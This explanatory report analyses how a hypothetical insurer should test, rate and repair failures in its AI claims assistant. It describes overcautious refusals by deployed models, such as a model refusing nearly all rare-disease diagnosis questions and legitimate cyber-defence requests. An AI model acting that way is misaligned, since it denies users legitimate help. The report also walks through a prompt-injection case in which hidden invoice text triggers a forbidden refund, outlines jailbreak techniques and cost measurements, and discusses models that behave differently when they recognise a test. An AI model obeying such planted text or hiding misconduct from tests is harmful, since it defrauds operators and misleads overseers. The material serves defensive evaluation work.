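A model's ability to tell tests from real use is difficult to measure. Li and colleagues found that a set of questions that works well for one model can work badly for another, and can understate its score by up to 0.08. Which model had written the real-use transcript accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in the answers. The models tended to take conversations with Claude for real use, whichever model was judging. The real-use transcripts came from public collections, which may differ from a company's private traffic.

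The benchmark shows whether models can recognise a test when asked. It does not show that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Li and colleagues treat the score as an upper limit, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked probably won't do so on its own. That limit still assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

Recognising a test can also affect a model's behaviour in opposite directions. A model may behave unusually well because it expects somebody to check, or it may do something harmful because it assumes that a simulation has no victims. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance with a request to written reasoning in which the model describes the suspected test as one of capabilities. It argues against trying to reduce a single overall rate of recognition, because that rate combines kinds of recognition that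 have different effects. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments with 37 open models, likewise concludes that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

Nobody can therefore correct a test result for the model's recognition of the test in the way that the insurer corrects for careless doctors. Neither the size nor the direction of the effect is clear. A larger sample doesn't help, because 30,000 conversations that the model recognises as a test only show more precisely how it behaves in tests.

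To check whether the model behind the assistant can recognize a test, the insurer can mix its S1 test conversations with real customer letters and ask the model which are which. If the model does little better than guessing, recognition is less likely to have distorted the result. If it does well, the insurer should rewrite the test conversations to look more like real ones and give more weight to the S1 sample it takes in the first weeks after release.

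### Claims that each result supports

| Result | What the insurer may claim | What it may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous answers in 3,000 independent, realistic conversations, read by doctors who miss nothing | With 95% confidence, the rate is below 1 in 1,000, so S1 is met | The assistant never gives dangerous advice, or resists attackers |
| One dangerous answer in the same sample | With 95% confidence, the rate is below about 1 in 630 | S1 is met, or the true rate is above 1 in 1,000 |
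| No dangerous answers, but the doctors catch only 80% of them | With 95% confidence, the rate is below about 1 in 800 | S1 is met |
| One reproduced payment caused by a hidden instruction | The assistant fails C1 | Real attackers will succeed at a particular rate |
| No forbidden payment or disclosure in one 40-hour campaign | The assistant passes C1 against this team | Another team would probably fail too |
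| Several teams find a planted weakness but find none in the real assistant | The assistant probably has no weakness of that kind | It has no subtler weakness |
| An attack works in 2% of independent attempts | 100 attempts will succeed at least once with probability 87% | The assistant is 98% secure |
| A lower attack success rate after a repair, with the same goals, access, attempts and judge errors | The repair helped against these attacks | The assistant is safer against other attacks |
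| 520 clean prompts for a failure that may occur once in 10,000 uses | With 95% confidence, the rate on such prompts is below 1 in 174 | The failure is as rare as it needs to be |
| A clean result from a model that can recognise the test | The model behaved well during the test | It will behave equally well with customers |

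## Rating one finding for safety, security and risk

The insurer's campaign has produced two failures. In F1, a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice and uploads it, and the claims assistant issues a 400-euro refund that the insurer's rules do not allow. The testers submitted the invoice 300 times, and the assistant issued the refund six times. F2 comes from the version of the S1 sample in which the doctors found one dangerous reply in 3,000 conversations about symptoms. A customer with chest pain asked whether his policy covered a private clinic, and the assistant added that the pain was probably muscular and could wait until Monday.

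Before anyone can decide what to do about either failure, someone has to check that it is real, find out whether another tester has already reported it, trace its cause, rate it and assign it to someone who must deal with it. Security teams call this work triage.

### Confirming, merging and tracing a failure

A colleague could easily dismiss F1 by mistake. Each attempt fails with probability 0.98, so if she submits the invoice 20 times, she has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no refund. She needs 149 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. She also submits the invoice without the hidden instruction, as C1 requires, and gets no improper refund in 300 attempts.

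Repeating F2 matters less, because S1 limits a share of conversations and the reply counts even if the assistant never gives it again. The doctors' judgement does need checking, because a second reading can change verdicts. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research non-profit FAR.AI, compared an automatic judge's verdicts with human labels on 600 replies to jailbreak attempts and found 84 disagreements. Reviewers who saw neither verdict then labelled those 84 replies again and overturned the original human label in 18. The doctor who settles a disagreement over F2 should therefore not know how the other two voted.

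Next, the insurer has to merge duplicates. One tester may report white text in an invoice, another tiny text and a third a comment in the file's properties. Timm and colleagues had the same problem with hundreds of jailbreaks built from a shared set of techniques. They measure the overlap between two attacks by dividing the number of techniques the attacks share by the number used in either, so two attacks that share three techniques out of five overlap by 0.6. They then discount near-duplicates much as Kaur discounts similar test conversations. Ten equally successful attacks count as only 1.8 attacks if every pair overlaps by 0.5.

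The insurer has only a handful of reports, so it can use a simpler test: if one repair would stop both attacks, they belong in one record, with every variant attached for later tests. F1 and the false advice about the boiler are harder to classify. Both depend on the document reader passing hidden text to the model, but F1 costs the insurer money while the boiler advice could kill a family, so they need separate, linked records.

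To trace the cause of F1, engineers change one part at a time and repeat the attack. They find that the document reader passes on text no human reader would see, the model treats this text as an instruction, and the payment software does not check whether the refund matches an approved claim. Changing any of these would have prevented the six refunds. If the engineers recorded only "the model was fooled", nobody would think to check the payment software.

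The person who rates a finding should not be the one whose budget pays for the repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that AI developers assess jailbreak reports privately and have an incentive to play them down. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a stake in outside testing, but the incentive he describes exists in any company.

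### Three ratings for each finding

F1 fails C1 outright, because C1 allows no forbidden payment. One refund in 300 attempts would have had the same result.

Whether F1 also breaks R1, the limit of 20,000 euros a month on expected wrongful refunds, depends on how often people try it. The average loss per attempt is:

6/300 × 400 euros = 8 euros

At 200 attempts a month, the expected loss is 1,600 euros, which is within R1. At 5,000 attempts it is 40,000 euros, twice the limit. The insurer already expects to lose 9,600 euros a month to honest errors and common fraud, so the total reaches the limit at 1,300 attempts. Six refunds in 300 attempts do not rule out a true success rate of 4 per cent, and at that rate the total reaches the limit at 650 attempts. Nobody knows how many attempts there will be, and Khlaaf calls estimating such probabilities for AI systems an open problem. The finance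 director can state the number of attempts at which F1 becomes unacceptable, but she can't yet say that F1 meets R1.

F2 has no bearing on C1, and it doesn't establish whether S1 is met. If 10,000 conversations a month mention symptoms, the observed rate would mean about three dangerous replies, which is within S1's limit of ten, but the upper bound of 1 in 630 would mean about 16. R1 counts only wrongful refunds, so it doesn't apply to F2. An entry of zero would still be wrong, because a court could order the insurer to pay a dead customer's family far more than 20,000 euros.

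| | F1: refund through a hidden instruction | F2: dangerous reply about chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (S1) | Not affected | Not shown: upper bound 1 in 630, limit 1 in 1,000 |
| Security (C1) | Failed: 6 forbidden refunds in 300 attempts | Not affected |
| Risk (R1) | Not shown: 1,600 euros at 200 attempts a month, 40,000 at 5,000 | Not covered: possible compensation unknown |
| Strictest rating | Failed | Not shown |
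| Owner | Head of information security | Chief medical adviser |
| Linked finding | False advice about the boiler | None |

The insurer's ratings, from strictest to least strict, are "failed", "not shown" and "met". Each finding takes the strictest rating it receives, and the owner of the requirement with that rating becomes the owner of the finding. Microsoft has a similar rule for Windows. If an attacker can combine a flaw with the system's normal behaviour to achieve a more serious kind of attack, the flaw gets the more serious rating.

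This rule is crude because a forbidden payment of one cent fails C1 just as one of 100,000 euros does. The strictest rating should therefore determine only whether a finding stays open, and the details in the record should determine which finding the engineers work on first.

A single average score would be worse. Suppose the insurer marks each finding from 0 to 10 in each domain. F1 might get 0 for safety, 9 for security and 3 for risk, and F2 might get 9, 0 and 3. Both would average 4, so the directors would see two moderate problems, when in fact one requirement has failed and another lacks evidence. The average would also fall if the finance director assumed fewer attempts, even though the assistant still followed instructions in strangers' invoices.

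### Three severity schemes in use

Companies rarely invent their own ratings. For flaws in ordinary software, many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, version 4.0 came out on 1 November 2023 and its score reflects severity. The assessor enters how an attacker reaches the system, whether the attacker needs a login, whether someone else has to act, and how badly the attack damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and others connected to it.

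The basic score does not account for how many people exploit the flaw or what the system is for. An organisation can add information about current attacks and its own circumstances. Until it does, the scheme uses worst-case values, according to *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification from FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS. Safety is one of the supplemental entries, which do not change the score. However, an organisation that adapts the score to its own circumstances can count harm to people as an effect on other systems.

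An assessor can rate F1 by assuming that the fraudster uploads the invoice over the internet with an ordinary customer login, needs no special conditions or help, and does limited damage to the integrity of the insurer's payments. A worked example from OWASP, the software security foundation, has the same entries and scores 5.3, or Medium. The assessor could instead argue that an attack which usually needs many attempts depends on special conditions, which would lower the score. Either way, the score does not depend on the 400 euros or the number of attempts a month.

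OWASP has drafted its own scheme for AI agents, AIVSS, now at version 0.8. It starts with the CVSS score and adds to it according to what the agent can do:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (*F*/10) × *T*] × *M*

*F* is the sum of the scores for ten factors, such as whether the agent acts without human approval. Each factor is scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 0.5 for an attack that is only theoretical, 0.97 for one that somebody has demonstrated and slightly more for one that criminals already use. *M* is 1 if the safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong and tested.

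The claims assistant might get full marks for paying without approval and for acting on ordinary language. It might get half marks for its tools, use of context, variability, incomplete records and short memory, and none for the other three factors, so *F* is 4.5. F1 then scores 7.4 (High) if the assessor judges the insurer's safeguards to be weak, 6.1 (Medium) if partial, and 4.9 if strong. The 4.9 is lower than the original CVSS score, although OWASP describes that score as the "baseline risk floor".

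The scheme also leaves little room to set priorities. OWASP's ten worked examples start with CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but the scheme rates seven of them Critical and three High. That may be because OWASP picked dangerous examples. OWASP sensibly advises comparing bands, ignoring small differences within a band and never averaging scores across findings, because the difference between 5 and 6 may not mean the same as the difference between 9 and 10.

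Microsoft rates the severity of AI vulnerabilities using named levels. Prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, it is Important. F1 would be Important if a dishonest repair firm wrote the invoice and an honest customer uploaded it. If the fraudster uploads it to his own account, there is no other user, so no row in Microsoft's table clearly fits. The insurer could reasonably choose Critical, since the assistant uses the insurer's authority to pay him and nobody has to click anything.

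If an injection changes only what the model writes, Microsoft calls it a content-related issue and gives it no severity in this table. It assesses such issues under its responsible AI principles instead. The false advice about the boiler would be in this group, even though it is the most dangerous thing the testers found. Microsoft also puts the extraction of system prompts out of scope, whatever they contain.

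| | CVSS 4.0 | OWASP's AIVSS 0.8 | Microsoft's AI classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Access, difficulty and technical damage | The same, plus the agent's powers and safeguards | Type of attack, whose data or authority it reaches, need for a click |
| Leaves out | Success rate, money lost, number of attempts | Success rate, money lost, number of attempts | Success rate, money lost, severity of harmful advice |
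| F1 | 5.3, Medium | 7.4, High, with weak safeguards | Important or Critical, depending on who uploads the invoice |
| F2 | No natural score, because nobody attacked | No natural score, because it needs a CVSS score | No severity |

All three schemes help with the security rating of F1, but none can replace the doctors' or the finance director's ratings. Intigriti, which is in the business of paying outsiders to find flaws, takes a similar view in *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*. It considers CVSS the right tool for many AI security findings, but argues that rating safety findings requires information specific to the customer.

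### What an attack costs the attacker

F1's risk rating depends on the number of attempts, which depends partly on how much effort an attack takes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies measured effort in time. Some models that had taken 10 minutes to jailbreak took 7 hours six months later, although testers eventually jailbroke every system. A count of jailbroken systems would not have shown that improvement.

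In July 2026 FAR.AI published a leaderboard that measures effort in dollars, ranking models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on at least 75 per cent of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each has 72 requests, so a universal jailbreak must work on at least 54 of them.

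The team collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It prepared 1,500 attacks for each model. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If at least half succeeded, it tried 24 new requests, and it ran the full 72 only if at least half succeeded again.

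| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About 58 dollars |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About 278 dollars |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Above 14,200 dollars |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Above 14,200 dollars |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok, 77 per cent of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6 per cent of the random attacks.

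The costs of 58 and 278 dollars are simple averages, the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Such an average treats ten versions of one trick as ten discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who tests each candidate briefly, checks the promising ones on about 100 requests and stops at the first success:

cost = price per request × requests per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near-duplicates

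For cyber threats on Grok, this gives 206 dollars. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives 24 dollars for the same domain, apparently from the simple average. The models rank the same either way, so the dollar figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The announcement also claims that 58 dollars was enough for an attack that worked on Grok in every domain, but the full report records no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

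For the two models with no successful attacks, Timm and colleagues calculated the cost using three successes in 1,000 candidates, roughly the highest rate compatible with finding none. They write that they are 95 per cent confident an attacker would have to spend at least 14,200 dollars. This claim is too strong, because the formula gives an average cost. At three successes in 1,000, an attacker needs 333 candidates on average, but has a 26 per cent chance of succeeding within the first 100. The same 14,200 dollars appears for biology on Grok and Gemini, although the formula includes each model's price per request. The figure is best read as the cost above which this test is no longer informative.

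The zeros are also less reassuring because the automatic judge missed 23.6 per cent of real jailbreaks when checked against human labels. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent and fall short of the bar. In biology the judge missed a third, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67 per cent. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because the team found ten biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues argue that such errors don't affect the comparison between models, but the human check included no successful jailbreak of a Claude or GPT model, so it could not measure how often the judge misses jailbreaks of those models.

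### A minimum test

FAR.AI turned these attacks into a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. A model meets the standard if its developer has deployed reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards that prevent every known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that developers have described publicly and that several already use, such as filters on requests and replies, and programs that monitor a model's reasoning.

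Failing is strong evidence of a weakness, because someone has broken the model with methods that its competitors withstand. Passing shows much less, and FAR.AI itself calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The team excluded attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which it considers especially effective against the best-defended models. It tested only conversations, not agents with tools, and it did not check whether the answers were accurate enough to help anyone build a weapon. The 1,500 attacks are also a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

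The insurer can apply the idea of attacker cost to F1 without running a leaderboard. Finding the hidden instruction took skill, but anyone can copy it once it is public, so the cost of repeating the attack matters more than the cost of discovering it. Each attempt earns the fraudster 8 euros on average. If the insurer blocks every sender after ten attempts, each false identity earns him about 80 euros, and the fraud loses money once an identity and ten invoices cost more than that. The finance director could then defend a lower estimate of attempts under R1, but F1 would still fail C1.

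## Choosing fixes when the domains conflict, and testing them again

The insurer has two failures to fix. F1, the hidden instruction that obtained a 400-euro refund, breaks C1. F2, the reply that told a customer with chest pain to wait until Monday, leaves S1 unproven. The insurer could fix each failure in several places, but a change that helps meet one requirement can make another harder to meet.

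### Six places for a repair

| Place | Safety | Security | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Better advice, or refusals where a customer needs help | Fewer obeyed instructions, but rarely none | Lower average loss, expensive to retest |
| Input and output filters | Can stop dangerous advice before the customer sees it | Catch many attacks and miss some | Running costs and delayed claims |
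| Permissions | Little, because advice needs no permission | Can rule out particular payments and disclosures | Cap the loss |
| Human approval | Works if a qualified person reads the reply in time | Stops improper payments that the clerk notices | Also catches honest errors, but costs wages |
| Monitoring | Finds a pattern, usually after somebody has had bad advice | Reveals repeated attempts, so that staff can block the sender | Shortens a run of losses |
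| Withdrawal of a feature | Removes bad advice along with good | Closes the route | Ends the loss and the benefit |

Training changes what a model tends to do, so it can lower a failure rate but seldom brings it to zero. It sometimes also makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. If training cut F1's success rate from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, it would help with R1, but the assistant would still fail C1.

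In their survey of AI agents, Qi and colleagues place controls at every stage of an agent's work. Filters check what the agent reads, other programs check its plan against fixed limits, permissions restrict what it does, and logs record all of it. Qi and colleagues warn that extra safeguards can prevent disasters but also make the agent less useful or more expensive.

Permissions work best where the harm requires an action, such as a refund. They don't help with F2, where the words themselves are dangerous.

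Withdrawing a feature is a quick but imprecise fix. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. It explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the filter.

For F2, an output filter would be better than a similar ban on discussing symptoms, because a customer with chest pain who reads "I can't discuss medical matters" might also wait until Monday. The filter would recognise urgent symptoms, remove any medical advice the model has written and insert a message from the insurer's doctors telling the customer to call an ambulance. The customer would still get his answer about the private clinic. A false alarm only adds a few seconds of reading, so the insurer can make the filter very sensitive.

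### A filter for F1 and an approval step

False alarms are a bigger problem for F1. Suppose the insurer installs a filter that holds any document that seems to contain instructions to the assistant, so that a clerk can review it. The insurer receives 100,000 documents a month, of which 200 are attacks. The filter catches 95 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other documents.

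| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Honest documents | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| All documents | 1,188 | 98,812 | 100,000 |

Only 16 per cent of the flagged documents are attacks. The other 998 belong to honest customers, whose claims are delayed. Some false alarms are hard to avoid, because every invoice contains an instruction to pay somebody. With about five false alarms for each attack, the clerk may start releasing flagged documents without reading them properly.

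If the filter's misses have nothing to do with whether an attack would have worked, the success rate per attempt falls to:

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

An attacker who makes 100 attempts still succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. This is down from 87 per cent, but C1 allows no successes.

The assumption of independence may overstate the filter's benefit. At a success rate of 2 per cent, the 200 attacks would produce about four refunds a month, and all four could come from the ten attacks the filter misses. This could happen if the instructions that read most like ordinary business prose were the ones that both got past the filter and worked on the assistant. The filter would then catch 95 per cent of attacks without preventing any refunds. The insurer should therefore measure the filter's catch rate on attacks that have worked, as well as on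 all attacks.

Even if the misses are independent, the filter is poor value under R1 alone at 200 attempts a month. It reduces the expected loss from 1,600 euros to 80, but if a clerk needs five minutes to check each flagged document, the checks take 99 hours. They then cost more than the filter saves at any wage above about 15 euros an hour. At 5,000 attempts a month, the filter would save 38,000 euros, and the finance director would probably want it.

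The alternative is to require approval for payments. A clerk who spends three minutes on each of the 8,000 monthly refunds needs 400 hours a month. Unlike the filter, she might also catch some of the honest errors and common fraud that cost the insurer 9,600 euros a month. But F1 would cause only about one improper refund in every 2,000 she reviews, and something so rare is easy to miss. If she catches 95 per cent of them, an attempt succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time, the same as with the filter.

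The insurer can get most of this benefit with less work. The payment software pays a refund automatically if the amount and account match a claim that the claims department has already approved, and sends every other refund to a clerk. The refund in F1 matched no approved claim, so the software would stop it every time, however the fraudster worded his invoice. If 5 per cent of honest refunds also lack a match, the clerk has 400 refunds to check, which takes 20 hours. The assistant must not be able to mark a claim as approved, because otherwise a fraudster could write an invoice that instructs it to do so before requesting the refund.

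This check is the better fix for F1, though a careless clerk could still approve the refund. It does not stop a document from making the assistant disclose a file or tell a family to relight a dangerous boiler. The filter also covers those attacks, and the harm they could do may justify 998 delays. The insurer could reduce the delays by making the document reader discard any text that a person could not see on the page.

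### What deployed filters refuse and cost

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that mainly block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are smaller AI programs trained from written rules about what a model may and may not help with. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first generation raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model.

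*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design that needs less computing. A probe, which is a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces internally, checks every exchange and passes about 5.5 per cent to a second program, which reads the question and answer together. The team ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic from December 2025, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of queries for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1 per cent to computing.

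The new design accounts for less of the drop from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent than it seems to. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073 per cent of real traffic, and two of their intermediate versions refused less than the final one. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05 per cent as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts all refused traffic, some of which may have been harmful.

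Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. In about 198,000 attempts they found one serious weakness, an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The rebuilt older system had shown 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The new system is probably stronger, but this count alone is not conclusive, and the attempts were hardly independent.

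### Stricter refusal against patients and defenders

Anthropic chose to block far more requests to Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filters block anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The argument for this margin is that people with bad intentions can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Fable 5 can also do more damage than earlier models if a harmful request gets through.

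The margin affected many users with harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" made the system switch to a weaker model. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave Fable 5 eight sets of medical questions. It refused 17.4 per cent of the questions in MedQA, which resemble those in the American medical licensing exam, and 99.4 per cent of the cases in RareBench, which asks for the diagnosis of rare diseases. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none. Fable 5 correctly answered 96.6 per cent of the MedQA questions it did not refuse, which was at least as accurate as the other models.

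Anthropic's documentation describes passing blocked questions to a weaker model, which would reduce the harm of blocking them. Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of this in 1,945 refusals through the API. They also report that refusals on RareBench varied with the type of disease. They attribute the counts behind that comparison to the original run, but the counts add up to the totals for a second run with a reworded prompt.

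Exam questions are a severe test because many are about the mechanisms of disease. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) recorded far fewer refusals across 610 mental-health conversations.

| Questions | System | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic, December 2025 | Filter for Claude Sonnet 4.5, run in the background | 0.05% |
| MedQA, published July 2026 | Fable 5 | 17.4% |
| RareBench, published July 2026 | Fable 5 | 99.4% |
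| Mental-health conversations, published August 2026 | Fable 5 | 0.5% |
| The same conversations | Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% |

A false-refusal rate therefore means little unless readers know which questions were refused. Most of the ten questions that Opus 5 refused were about psychiatric drugs or came from people writing as clinicians, so one group can be refused often even when the overall rate is low.

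Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. In August 2026 it reported that a new biology filter had reduced switches to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in its own tests, mainly by allowing questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. It did not report how many harmful requests the new filter misses, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change weakened protection.

In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool. Part of the drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not write programs that exploit them. The figure therefore reflects more than the filter's improvement at telling defenders from attackers.

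Even a well-designed filter has difficulty telling defenders from attackers, because both use the same words. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All of the requests were legitimate, yet three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of them, counting vague or evasive answers as refusals. The models refused 43.8 per cent of the requests about system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attack.

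Students who said they had permission got more refusals, 21.8 per cent against 11.6. Removing the claim from the same requests reduced refusals to 13.7 per cent. There was some reason for the extra refusals, because an attacker can also type "I'm on the blue team", which makes a typed claim poor evidence of who somebody is. These models are old, and newer ones may react differently.

One approach is to judge a request by its content instead of its claimed purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes weighing how much an answer would contribute to an attack and how risky that attack is against the answer's value for defence and how often legitimate users need it. Technical difficulty affects both sides of the comparison. Another approach is to check identity outside the conversation, as Anthropic does when it offers vetted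 defenders and life scientists versions with looser filters. This is sensible for professionals with an employer and a track record, but a patient who wants to understand his lab results can't join a verification programme, so the ordinary filter has to work for him.

### Monitoring against privacy

A filter that checks one message at a time cannot recognise an attack spread over many messages. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic explains that sophisticated misuse can run across several sessions and accounts, sometimes using login details stolen from a legitimate company. From Fable 5 onwards, it therefore kept business customers' data for 30 days. Many customers objected, especially in regulated industries such as banking, which have strict rules about who may see certain information.

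Anthropic's answer is to leave the data in storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Anthropic's programs will search the data for signs of serious misuse and send warnings to the customer, whose staff will investigate. Anthropic plans to introduce this in stages from autumn 2026, and eligible customers can use Fable 5 without data retention until then. The arrangement suits a bank if someone steals its passwords and misuses the model. It offers less protection if the customer is misusing the model, because by default the customer also does the human review.

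OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system, in which OpenAI also receives a limited signal with the type and severity of the suspected misuse. Its staff do not see the conversation, but the customer can share it to contest a decision. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for review and must report by law. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not check the central privacy claim before OpenAI published a technical paper, planned for September.

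These designs reduce the conflict but do not remove it. A program still has to read everything, and someone has to trust it to report only what it should. A company that sees only "suspected fraud, high severity" also cannot easily tell a false alarm from a real one.

The insurer can collect less because it knows what it is looking for. To block a sender after ten suspicious documents, it needs the sender's account number, the date and the filter's result, but not the medical letter attached to the claim. To catch a fraudster who uses several names, it can also compare the bank accounts that would receive the refunds. S1 is harder because doctors have to read real conversations about symptoms. They could read a random sample with the names removed, and the insurer could delete the sample once they agree on their verdicts.

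### Publishing a flaw against spreading it

If the insurer publishes F1, other companies can check whether their assistants obey hidden text in invoices, but fraudsters can copy the attack.

Software security has long favoured disclosure. In a draft framework for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic cites the view of security researchers and the US government that reporting vulnerabilities responsibly usually helps defenders more than attackers. But publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity under the same framework, even though the model hasn't changed, because one of the four scores is for discoverability. A technique that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero, while a public one gets the full score.

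A jailbreak can become less severe once the flaw it helps find is public. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now be rated harmless because every scanner detects the flaw.

Jailbreaks can take longer to fix than flaws in ordinary software. A software maker can often correct the faulty code, but a jailbreak may exploit an ability that the model needs for its normal work. The framework allows assessors to raise the rating of a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon. A slow fix is also a reason to hold back the details for longer.

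Researchers can often describe a weakness without publishing a working attack. Cunningham and colleagues explain that attackers had evaded the older filters by scattering a forbidden question through harmless text, or by making the model answer in code words. They illustrate both methods with harmless or incomplete examples and publish them together with a defence. The insurer could similarly send the working attack only to the makers of the model and the document reader, agree with them on a publication date, and then publish the type of attack and the repair without the invoice itself. If the makers do nothing by that date, other insurers still need a warning.

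Companies face a similar choice about whether to reveal their safeguards. Anthropic at first used some filters on Fable 5 without telling users when they had intervened. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that visible filters have to be robust because attackers can probe them, whereas invisible ones can be narrower and faster to build. Anthropic then called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the interventions visible. Users need to know when a safeguard has intervened, because a customer who thinks a delay is routine won't know to appeal. The insurer should tell him that a clerk is checking his document, but need not say which sentence caused the check.

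### Tester access against protection of the model

Testers find more if they can see how a system works and switch off its safeguards. But a version that allows this would also be the most useful one for a criminal to steal, and the model's written reasoning helps competitors copy its abilities.

For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a version without safeguards, along with access to the raw reasoning. In return, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. METR discloses these terms at the top of its report, so readers can take them into account.

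Protection against copying can also obstruct honest testers. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API users from editing the model's earlier messages while keeping its reasoning in place, because copiers had used such edits to extract the reasoning. Testers who alter a conversation to see how the model would respond could lose that method too.

Opening the test to more people is only a partial substitute for deep access. In Cunningham and colleagues' paid programme, no tester found an attack that got full answers to all eight questions past an intermediate version of the filters. Experts outside the programme did find such attacks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. It is better to give a few vetted experts deep access, under terms that let them publish their main conclusions, and to give everyone else the ordinary product and a place to report what they find. The problem is smaller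 for the insurer because its C1 testers can know every safeguard and still work on a copy that contains only invented customers.

### Testing the repair

After METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026, OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but CNA reports that neither organisation had verified the fixes. Similarly, the insurer should not close F1 just because its engineers say they have fixed it.

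The engineers should first replay the attack. The assistant obeyed the invoice in only 2 per cent of attempts, so 300 replays would test the new payment check about six times. The engineers should therefore also send the payment software the exact refund order from the six successful attacks, without involving the model. Each of these trials tests the check, which should reject every order. If the insurer had retrained the model instead, it could not bypass the model in this way. It would need about 3,000 replays without a successful attack to show with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate of this one invoice had fallen below 0.1 per cent.

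A successful replay shows that the repair stops an attack the engineers already know. When Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters, Anthropic trained a new filter and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. CAISI's assessment is more informative about other attacks, though Anthropic gives none of its figures.

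The insurer's testers therefore try variants as well. They move the instruction from white text to the file's properties, translate it, photograph it or split it between two documents. They also change its goal, for example by asking for ten refunds of 40 euros or for a new bank account on an approved claim. The bank account request could get past a check that compares only amounts.

After that, a new team should test the repair with an adaptive attack. The team gets another 40 hours and a description of the payment check. It might find that an impatient clerk approves anything marked "urgent", a weakness that did not exist before the repair.

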